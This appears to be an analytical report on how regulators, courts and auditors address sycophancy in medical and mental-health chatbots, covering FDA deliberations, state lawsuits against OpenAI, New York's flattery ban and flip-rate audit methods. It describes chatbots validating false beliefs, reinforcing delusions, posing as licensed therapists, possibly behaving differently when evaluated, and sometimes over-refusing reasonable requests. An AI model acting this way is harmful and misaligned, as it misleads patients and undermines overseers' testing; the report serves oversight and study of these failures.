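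FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists the weaknesses the committee agreed on: hallucinations, confabulations (both terms for invented information), data drift and model bias. The list does not include sycophancy. A sycophantic reply that invents a fact would count as a hallucination, but one that only leaves out bad news or praises a dangerous plan probably would not. A developer who worked through the list could therefore test thoroughly for invented facts and never check whether the model gives in to patients.

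Members mostly discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who had refused therapy. They thought it could shorten waits and reach people in rural areas. They were much more worried about selling it without a prescription, which they would consider only for mild depression. They thought a version that diagnosed people itself would be riskier still, because depression can have medical causes that a chatbot would need to rule out. A sycophantic model might be especially bad at this, since it could simply agree with a patient who is sure that they are just sad.

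### What evidence a pliable model would need

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must independently demonstrate safety and effectiveness. Makers of low- to moderate-risk devices can use the 510(k) route by showing that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. A device with no such predecessor can take the De Novo route, and the FDA can attach special requirements, such as clinical data. Zuckerman argued that AI therapy should not go through 510(k) and that the other two routes should require randomised trials.

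A trial could still miss sycophancy if it measured only symptoms and satisfaction. For example, a chatbot might warmly agree with a depressed patient who believes that all her friends secretly despise her. She may feel understood, keep using it and score better on a depression questionnaire after four weeks, so the trial would count her as a success even though she no longer answers her friends' calls.

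Several of the committee's recommendations would make that mistake less likely. Members wanted trials to measure daily functioning as well as symptoms. Psychiatrist Omer Liran also wanted researchers to look for side effects such as isolation and AI psychosis. Another psychiatrist, John Torous, complained that much existing research shows only that people who used a product for two days felt better on the third than people who used nothing. The committee considered waiting lists a poor comparison. The FDA's briefing paper describes a better one, a sham product that matches the real one except for the therapy. For sycophancy, the most informative comparison might be an equally friendly chatbot that doesn't give in.

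Developers can test therapy chatbots in randomised trials, as a Dartmouth team did with its experimental chatbot, Therabot. Nicholas Jacobson told the committee that early versions, trained on support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write the training examples by hand. In the trial, the new version considerably improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But staff reviewed every message and stepped in when necessary, so the trial doesn't show how well the chatbot would work unsupervised.

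The committee also asked for false-negative rates for safety events, such as how often a device misses a sign of self-harm. An equivalent for sycophancy would be how often a model endorses a belief or plan that the patient's clinician would reject, including after the patient has insisted several times. Joyce Ho, a computer scientist on the committee, warned that current models can to some extent tell when someone is evaluating them, so a model that tests well might behave differently with patients.

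Even an accurate result may stop applying if the model changes. Liran pointed out that a therapy company that always used the latest GPT-4o would have passed the sycophantic update of April 2025 on to patients. Many therapy chatbots add training or instructions to another company's model, and Torous described the two as intertwined products that can each change. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, compared this to a 12-week trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, after which regulators need to know that patients are still getting fluoxetine.

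The FDA's main tool for managing changes to a device is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and their limits in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For a chatbot built on someone else's model, a sensible plan would fix the model's version and require the maker to repeat its sycophancy tests before switching versions. A plan that allowed automatic updates without those tests would provide little protection.

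Reports of harm are an even weaker safeguard. Manufacturers must report certain adverse events to the FDA, while patients and doctors may do so voluntarily. Dorsey asked who would report harm from chatbots that people use without a clinician. Sycophancy makes reports less likely, because patients who hear what they hoped to hear have no reason to complain. Someone therefore has to examine the conversations. Jacobson thought developers should test continuously and the FDA should audit their methods. Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel of MIT wanted the FDA to require access for independent testers. Such access would matter more for sycophancy, since a developer may profit from agreeable answers.

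### Europe and Britain

In the EU, too, whether a product counts as a medical device depends first on the purpose its maker gives it. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions normally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose is usually not regulated as a medical device in either the EU or the United States.

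Medical software that needs such an assessment and uses AI also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its maker has to manage foreseeable risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed changes to device law that would stop most of the duties from applying directly to medical devices.

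The duties do not mention sycophancy, but a maker could hardly claim to have managed the foreseeable risks of a patient chatbot without testing how it responds to patients' false beliefs. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* explains that this is difficult because the maker has to define, estimate and reduce the risks of one medical purpose, while the underlying model can do almost anything. A company can test its chatbot on a hundred false beliefs about antibiotics, but patients will have others that it did not test.

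Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002, which put much medical software in the lowest class, where makers can largely certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more of this software into classes that need independent assessment. It also runs the AI Airlock, where companies test AI devices under its supervision, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Stricter classes would help with chatbots sold for medical use, but not with a general assistant that agrees with what a user says about a drug such as amoxicillin.

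*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the EU and Britain expect makers to assess and validate each change to a medical device. A sudden shift like GPT-4o's would be hard to reconcile with this expectation. The review concludes that existing language models probably do not meet medical-device rules, although the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

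### Licensing laws

States license doctors and therapists, so they can restrict who offers treatment whether or not the FDA considers a chatbot a device. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) lists Illinois among the states that had addressed the subject before the FDA's meeting. The Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

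This law could stop a company from selling an AI therapist in Illinois, whether the product is sycophantic or corrects its users. It does not cover advice about antibiotics or brain aneurysms. It probably does not cover general chatbots that are not advertised as therapy either, although many people use them for emotional support.

Other laws target chatbots that pose as clinicians. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed person is giving the advice. Nevada bars companies from claiming their AI can provide professional mental health care. The researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong told the FDA's committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

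Labelling a chatbot as AI doesn't make its advice less agreeable. It can tell a user that it is software and still say that a changing mole is nothing to worry about. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labelling a reply as AI did not reduce its influence. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the FDA's committee, argued that reminders cannot overcome people's tendency to defer to machines, and that regulators may have to limit what the systems are allowed to do.

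### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah, by contrast, began a pilot in October 2026 in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then reviews a weekly sample.

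In the first stage, the physician could catch a mistake the AI made by agreeing with the patient before it did any harm. For example, someone with rosacea might insist that it is acne, and the AI might agree. A physician who saw only the AI's summary could easily approve the prescription, while one who saw the photographs and the conversation would be more likely to notice the error. In the later stages, the patient may already be using the treatment before anyone reviews the case.

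The number of patients also limits what the early checks can show. If patients talked the AI into a wrong prescription once in every 200 cases, and physicians always noticed, there would still be a 61% chance of finding no such mistake among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance among the first 500. A weekly sample of 20 would contain none in about nine weeks out of ten. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that finding no errors in the first stage is weak evidence about uncommon errors. If the company later changed the model, the early reviews would also provide little evidence about the new version.

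The pilot's best protection may be that the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, so it cannot prescribe an opioid however hard a patient pushes. This limits the harm from sycophancy without anyone having to detect it, but it works only for narrow products, since a general chatbot has no such list.

### What stricter rules could cost

The main argument against stricter rules is that many people have no better source of advice. According to the FDA's briefing paper, 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness, and they often don't get consistent treatment. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the committee, pointed out that someone in distress at one in the morning may wait a long time even for a crisis line. Philip Rutherford, of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing, thought that something was better than nothing "with appropriate controls". Liran agreed, but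 only if the benefits outweigh the risks.

The argument also applies to physical emergencies. Weissman noted that models often gave sound advice for bystanders, such as chest compressions for cardiac arrest or naloxone for an opioid overdose. A developer who blocked all medical answers to avoid device law would block this advice too. Review is also expensive, and small companies told the FDA that slow procedures and uncertain payment already keep useful products off the market. Jacobson warned against allowing AI therapy only by prescription or only for a single diagnosis, since many patients have several conditions and people are using unregulated chatbots in the meantime.

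These are good reasons not to ban medical advice from chatbots, but much weaker reasons to tolerate sycophancy. The person with the leftover amoxicillin still gets advice if the chatbot says that antibiotics don't work on colds. Requiring chatbots to correct dangerous misconceptions would still have drawbacks, because developers would have to pay for testing and some might make their models refuse reasonable requests, as happened when Chen and colleagues trained models to reject illogical ones.

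Committee members also worried that poorer patients would get chatbots while others saw human clinicians. Strict rules could leave those patients with neither, but lax rules could expose them to unchecked chatbots. Weissman expects states and hospitals to fill some of the gaps in federal oversight. Regardless of how the FDA classifies a chatbot, a hospital can at least refuse to buy it until the seller shows how it responds when patients say something mistaken.

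## How consumer law and chatbot design rules reach the behaviour

A general chatbot that is not covered by medical-device law is still a consumer product, so American consumer law forbids the business that offers it to deceive customers or treat them unfairly. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." States have also begun to write rules for how chatbots may behave in conversation. New York's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, explicitly mention sycophancy, but they are meant for children.

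### Deception and unfairness

Consumer cases usually claim either that a company deceived customers or that it treated them unfairly. A company deceives customers if its statements or omissions are likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter they care about. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. State laws vary, but many use similar tests, and they protect adults as well as children.

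Suppose a developer advertises its chatbot as reliable for health questions, although its own tests show that it often agrees when users say that antibiotics cure colds. This is a fairly straightforward case of deception, because the developer knows the advertisement is misleading. If the developer has promised nothing about health, the authorities would probably do better to argue unfairness. Users can hardly avoid the harm from a flattering answer if they cannot tell it is flattering, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described supportive and critical models as objective about equally often. Substantial injury would be harder to prove, because most experiments on medical sycophancy measure only how models reply.

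Deception law also has the awkward side effect of letting a company lower its risk by promising less. OpenAI's published Model Spec lists avoiding sycophancy as a default, so a prosecutor could compare ChatGPT's behaviour with it. A competitor that publishes no such aim is harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

### The attorneys general's letter

State attorneys general enforce most state consumer law. On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger or urging impulsive actions. Most of these examples follow OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update.

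Their definition of a delusional output is much broader than the name suggests. It covers anything false or likely to mislead, including a chatbot's suggestion that it is human. A wrong date for a battle would count, so a company could not tell from the definition which errors matter most.

The attorneys general argued that the companies had reason to know about the problem. They cited Sharma and colleagues' research to support the claim that training on human feedback favours answers that match users' beliefs, and OpenAI's admission that thumbs-up ratings can make this worse. This could matter in court, because a company that has read or written about a risk cannot easily argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

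They also called sycophancy a dark pattern, meaning a design that undermines people's ability to choose for themselves. This label fits less well because it usually refers to deliberate tricks, such as hiding the button that cancels a subscription, whereas the same letter describes developers making their models more sycophantic without intending to. It would fit better if a company had found that flattery kept users coming back and had left it in place for that reason.

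The letter links chatbots to several deaths, hospital stays for psychosis and cases of poisoning. For the poisonings, it cites a medical case report about bromide, a salt that is toxic in large amounts. Not all of these incidents show sycophancy, since a chatbot can contribute to a poisoning by being wrong. The attorneys general did not distinguish sycophancy from error, although the remedies differ. Better reference material might correct a false belief about bromide, but Ping and colleagues found that it did much less to stop models giving in when users challenged them.

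The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to 16 changes. Several dealt directly with sycophancy:

- Companies should test for harmful sycophancy before release and publish the results.
- They should train the people who rate answers to recognise it.
- They should recall a model if they cannot stop dangerous sycophantic answers.
- They should tell users who have received such answers.
- They should keep a warning about harmful answers permanently on the screen.

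Recalls are practical, since OpenAI began restoring the previous GPT-4o within days of fully releasing the update. Training raters would help only with the part of the reward that comes from paid raters, not with users' thumbs-up ratings or grading by other models. The permanent warning looks like the weakest idea, because in the experiment that Manoranjan and colleagues cite, warnings about sycophancy did not reduce a model's influence.

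A letter of this kind has no legal force, so a company could miss the deadline without penalty, but a court can enforce a subpoena. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 states led by New York served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. The states are seeking documents on sycophancy, health data, the treatment of minors, and how the company keeps users engaged. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively". Internal documents could show whether anyone at the company measured sycophancy and accepted it because users liked it, which outsiders cannot determine.

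### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot, which Kentucky brought against the maker of Character.AI. Florida then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Florida wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care and created a public nuisance, and to bar the company from describing ChatGPT as safe.

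According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the state's allegations about sycophancy draw on OpenAI's April 2025 statement that GPT-4o had leaned toward overly supportive answers. The statement is useful evidence because it comes from the company, though it concerns a version that OpenAI quickly withdrew.

The state also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy on its own, because a perfectly accurate chatbot would produce it too if "yes" were the right answer about 91% of the time. That is quite possible when people mostly ask for help or check things they half know. To show sycophancy, Florida would need to look at the conversations in which the user was wrong.

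On 14 October 2026 eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Five of the eight had signed the December letter, according to the list in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' allegation that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users to plan attacks. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites the parents of a teenager who died after taking a combination of drugs that, they say, ChatGPT had told him was safe.

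Experiments support the states' argument that people trust agreeable answers more and that such answers influence them, at least in personal disputes. There is less public evidence for their claim that OpenAI meant to make ChatGPT sycophantic. The company rewarded answers that users liked, but it says it did not foresee the result, and it reversed the update. The states may not have to prove intent, because many consumer laws require only that a claim was likely to mislead.

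The states suing OpenAI rely mostly on general statutes, such as Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act and the Kansas Consumer Protection Act (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). Nebraska also relies on a newer law about designing online services for children. Arizona's suit challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing (Open Magazine, *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*). A company can fix misleading marketing by rewriting it, but if Arizona wins on design, OpenAI might have to change how the model answers.

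OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people that many competing products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may date from before then. The states doubt that the current version is less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

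OpenAI's reply is mostly about children and does not answer the allegation that ChatGPT deceives adults, who get neither the teenage version nor parental controls. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day. Low use does not rule out sycophancy, since a single exchange is enough for ChatGPT to tell someone that two drugs are safe together.

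The states are following an approach that worked against Meta. New Mexico accused the company of telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when it knew otherwise, and won $375 million in penalties from a jury. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. The cases against Meta concerned safety claims and addictive design. Sycophancy is harder to present to a jury because an agreeable answer is often correct, and someone has to establish which answers were wrong.

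If the states win, a court could order OpenAI to run tests and make changes that benefit every user. The states could instead settle for money and better parental controls. They have also asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models that it cannot show to be aligned with human values, but that request has little to do with whether ChatGPT agrees with false claims, such as that antibiotics cure colds.

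### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025 it began a study of how companies check their AI companion chatbots' effects on children. The study does not accuse any company of breaking the law, but the agency can use what it learns in later cases.

The FTC can act for the whole country, which no state can, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. Instead it obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek fines if the company violates it. Such an order could require regular sycophancy tests covering all users' conversations, including adults' medical questions. Because sycophancy can return with any update, this long supervision might be more useful than a single fine.

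### New York's ban on flattery

Consumer law applies after a company has released a product and someone has complained. A New York law instead restricts in advance what companies' chatbots for minors may do. The state assembly passed the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October.

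The sycophancy rule in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) became much stricter before the bill passed. The first draft prohibited answers that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". The version that passed prohibits answers that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Neither version defines flattery or sycophancy. The table gives a likely reading of both versions for some replies to a 15-year-old.

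| Reply | First draft | Law as passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees that leftover amoxicillin will cure a cold | Probably prohibited | Probably prohibited |
| Insincerely praises a bad poem | Allowed | Probably prohibited |
| Accepts the user's wrong date in a history essay | Allowed | Probably prohibited |
| Opens an accurate answer with "Great question!" | Allowed | Unclear |
| Corrects the user kindly | Allowed | Probably allowed |

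The stricter wording makes violations easier to prove. Under the first draft, the state would have had to show that safety was at stake and that the chatbot put flattery first. Now it only has to show flattery or sycophancy. But the law also covers harmless compliments, and it gives companies no clear way to check whether they comply. Isley and colleagues found that common measures of sycophancy penalise considerate wording even when the verdict stays the same, so a regulator who relied on one of them might penalise a company because its chatbot is polite.

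The wording "with the user" also means that the law does not cover socially desirable responding, because a model that describes itself as calmer and kinder on a recognisable questionnaire is flattering itself rather than the user.

#### Who has to comply

The law binds operators, the companies that provide a chatbot to users in New York. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to what the user writes, so it reaches general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion chatbots, which keep up a personal relationship with the user. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, as well as customer-service bots and research or technical tools if they cannot discuss anything else. The first draft also allowed people to sue developers, but the law as passed puts duties only on operators, so a company that just supplies the model behind someone else's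 app may fall outside it.

A minor is anyone under 18. An operator may provide the prohibited features only if it has used an approved method to check that the user is not a minor, so adults who have not been checked should get the restricted version too. The law does not protect adults whose age the operator has confirmed, so a chatbot may lawfully tell such a user, for example a 40-year-old New Yorker, that a changing mole is nothing to worry about.

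Clicking a box that says "I am over 18" does not count as an age check. Until more detailed rules are in force, operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it. An operator is not liable if a teenager gets past an approved check, because the law defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor.

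#### Penalties

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. She can ask a court to stop a practice, to make the company pay damages and give up profits, or to order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them. The maximum fine is $25,000 per violation. The first draft also let injured users sue. Under that draft, if someone harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The final version omits both provisions, although families may still sue under other laws.

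The law has no rule for counting violations. Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day to teenagers in New York, and one in a thousand is flattering. If each flattering reply is a violation, the fines could reach $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year. If the whole product counts as one violation, the maximum fine is $25,000. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will never flatter anyone, so how seriously they take the ban will depend largely on how violations are counted.

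#### Other rules that affect medical advice

The law prohibits 12 kinds of feature, and some of these bans may affect health conversations more than the ban on flattery does. One forbids a chatbot to encourage minors not to seek help from licensed professionals or appropriate adults. If a teenager asks whether it is silly to worry about a mole, for example, the chatbot should not say that there is no need to see a doctor. The attorney general could enforce this rule without defining sycophancy.

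Another rule stops a chatbot from using anything the user said about their health more than 12 hours ago, or in any earlier session. This could reduce sycophancy, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a description of the user increased inappropriate agreement. It could also be dangerous. If a 16-year-old mentions a penicillin allergy on Monday and asks about leftover amoxicillin on Thursday, the chatbot is not allowed to take the allergy into account, even though amoxicillin is a penicillin.

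A third rule forbids unprompted questions about the user's emotions. If a teenager asked for the fatal dose of a painkiller, a strict reading might stop the chatbot from asking whether they were thinking of hurting themselves. However, the new law leaves New York's earlier companion law in place. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, that law has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. A court would probably read the two laws together, but the attorney general could remove the doubt by clarifying the rule.

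The attorney general can fix such problems by issuing regulations. New York's governors can also fix them by negotiating changes to bills, called chapter amendments, which MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) mentions. The wording on flattery could therefore change again.

### California

California's first companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement depends less on the state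 than it does in New York.

None of this prohibits sycophancy, and the reminders would probably do no more than other AI labels to weaken a flattering reply's influence.

In 2025, California's Assembly Bill 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from children if they were "foreseeably capable" of putting validation of a child's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. This is a better description of sycophancy than New York's, because it would permit agreement with a child who is right and would still cover agreement with a wrong date in an essay. But the test was very demanding, since almost any language model will occasionally agree with a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it might have amounted to a ban on minors' use of such products.

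In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that regulates the developer's process instead. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that developers must assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and undergo an independent compliance audit. This avoids punishing a company for a single bad reply, but it makes the law's effect depend on what the assessment covers. A developer that looked only for sexual content and self-harm could overlook a chatbot that agrees with teenagers about antibiotics, and an auditor might not notice unless the law or its regulations list sycophancy as a risk.

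### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban protects adults, applies to general chatbots and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement. On paper it is much more powerful than New York's law, but it has several conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
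2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to exclude sycophancy that arises by accident in training. The European Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, which give training on human feedback as one way a system can learn to manipulate people. A company that knew about the problem and did nothing would be in a weaker position than one that had tried to prevent it.

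The third condition is probably the bigger obstacle, because sycophantic answers tend to confirm what people already meant to do. Someone with leftover amoxicillin who asks a chatbot to agree that they should take it might well have taken it anyway. The case would be stronger if the person had been undecided, or if the chatbot had talked them out of an appointment they had already made. A separate provision bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. That ban might cover a chatbot that reinforces a psychotic user's delusions, though it also requires that the system materially distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm.

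China's internet regulator addressed emotional manipulation more directly in draft rules published for comment in December 2025. The rules covered AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. They barred providers from setting out to replace human relationships, control users' psychology or make them addicted, and from luring users into unreasonable decisions with "emotional traps". They also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

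The Chinese draft applied to adults and required no proof that a particular decision would have been different, so in those respects it went further than the European ban. Because it focused on emotional services, it might not cover an ordinary assistant that politely confirms a wrong diagnosis. The draft also required content to follow the state's political values, so other countries could hardly adopt it in full.

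### Vagueness and lost access

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The criticism applies to flattery, since researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Supporters could answer that consumer law has always used vague words such as "unfair", which courts and agencies have clarified case by case. But that took decades, and New York's operators have about two months between the signing and the first possible fine.

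Regulations could solve much of this. For example, the attorney general could adopt Li and colleagues' definition, which counts a reply as sycophantic only if yielding to the user made it less sound. The law would then permit "Great question!" but prohibit unsound agreement about amoxicillin. Operators would also lose an incentive to make chatbots contradict teenagers, which they might otherwise see as the safest way to avoid flattery.

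Operators may also decide that it is safest to exclude minors altogether. Teenagers would then lose sound advice as well as flattery, and those without a doctor or a trusted adult would lose the most. Newsom gave a similar reason for his 2025 veto. Some child-safety advocates would accept the loss for now. Common Sense Media urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product, and its founder, Jim Steyer, called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

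How bad the loss would be depends on what teenagers do instead. If they ask a parent or a pharmacist, they may be better off. If they lie about their age, they get the adult version, which is allowed to flatter them. Age checks make lying harder but burden adults, who have to prove their age to a company with which they may discuss their health.

### Free speech and federal pre-emption

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including speech to children. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* predicts that the company will argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected. This defence should be weaker against a claim of false advertising, because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. The defence is a greater threat to New York's law, which prohibits some answers because of their content. People are free to flatter one another, and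 in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors on First Amendment grounds.

Supporters of such laws reply that a chatbot is a product and that the state is regulating its design. They have some support from a May 2025 ruling in a case about a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal trial judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but the ruling does not bind courts in New York. A narrow ban on sycophancy that endangers a child's health would probably be easier to defend than a ban on all flattery, so the first draft was safer in this respect.

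Federal law can also override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Overriding a state law takes a valid federal law or regulation, or a court ruling, so the order cannot do it alone. Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI. The order also called for federal legislation that would leave states' child-safety laws in place.

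This exemption could help New York and California keep their rules for minors. A state that extended a ban on sycophancy to adults would have less protection if Congress adopted the order's approach. General consumer laws are probably safer, because they were not written for AI. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, defended the lawsuits by arguing that Congress had deliberated for more than a year while people came to harm, and that states could act quickly.

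## How an overseer could test for pleasing answers

An overseer can enforce a rule against sycophancy only if it can tell when a company has broken the rule. The rule therefore needs a defined behaviour, a test, a threshold and a consequence. New York's law sets a fine but neither defines flattery nor provides a way to measure it. The attorneys general asked companies to test for harmful sycophancy and publish the results, but did not say which results would be unacceptable.

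A complete rule might let a public chatbot abandon at most 5% of its correct medical answers when a user suggests a wrong one. An independent laboratory would check this before each major update, and the company would have to withdraw any update that failed. People could reasonably argue for a limit other than 5%, but with a specific limit the company would know what it had to achieve.

### Georgetown's proposals

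In November 2025, three former US consumer-protection officials, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, proposed 17 measures in Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* They were responding to OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT treats users in distress. OpenAI had chosen its own categories and warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones", so outsiders could not tell whether the problem was shrinking.

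| Area | Some of the measures | Who would act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product safeguards | Recall a chatbot if its dangerous sycophancy cannot be stopped; stop making money from minors' data | The company |
| Management | Make named executives responsible; tie performance reviews to safety; protect staff who report problems | The company, with regulators receiving reports |
| Independent audits | Audit models; assess risks to children; publish research on memory and long sessions | Government agencies, or auditors whose work they can review, audit the models; the company does the rest and shares its child-safety assessments with auditors and government bodies |
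| Public disclosure | Publish test results before release; log incidents and fixes; notify affected users | The company |

The notices to users are modeled on the Federal Trade Commission's order requiring Flo, a period-tracking app, to tell users it had shared their health information.

The audits matter most, because without them the public depends on the company's own figures. But the proposals don't specify what the auditors should measure or what result would trigger a recall. Georgetown Law doubts that companies will adopt the measures voluntarily, because some measures could reduce revenue. The attorneys general requested several of the same measures five weeks later. California's 2026 law requires an independent audit covering risks to children.

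An auditor with access to internal records could also check whether a company has compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of its chatbot to see which kept more users, a question from Georgetown Law's earlier list. Testing the chatbot from outside would not reveal this.

### Asking each question twice

The flip rate is a good basis for an audit because it concerns the content of an answer and not its tone. An auditor could measure it in five steps:

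1. Collect medical questions with settled answers, and have doctors approve a plausible wrong answer to each.
2. Ask each question neutrally in a new conversation, and keep those that the chatbot answers correctly.
3. Ask these again in new conversations, with the wrong answer as the user's suggestion, such as that leftover amoxicillin will cure a cold.
4. Ask them once more without the suggestion, to see how often the answer changes anyway.
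5. Count the answers that went from right to wrong in steps 3 and 4.

A model's flip rate can depend heavily on which questions it is asked. In Ping and colleagues' experiment, models gave in to the user's false claim in 16.6% of trials about risk factors and disease prevalence, but in only 1.8% of trials about what a disease is and how it develops. A company that chose its own questions could lower its flip rate without improving its model. The auditor should therefore draw questions at random from a large pool, keep them secret and report the results for each category separately.

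An audit should test suggestions made both with the question and after the answer, because the timing can reverse how models rank. When the false claim came with the question, Qwen3-235B agreed with it 0.15% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 0.81%. When the user objected to a correct answer the model had already given, the rates were 2.69% for Qwen3 and 0.41% for GPT-OSS.

Huang and Zhang (2026) found in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that the wording of the objection also matters. Using 240 moral questions, they compared each objection with a control that left it out, as in step 4. When the user stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, but a mild doubt added only 5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opposite opinion added 3 points and the mild doubt added 15. Across ten models, the rankings for the two kinds of objection were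 almost unrelated. Moral questions differ from medical ones, but these results are a good reason not to rely on one wording.

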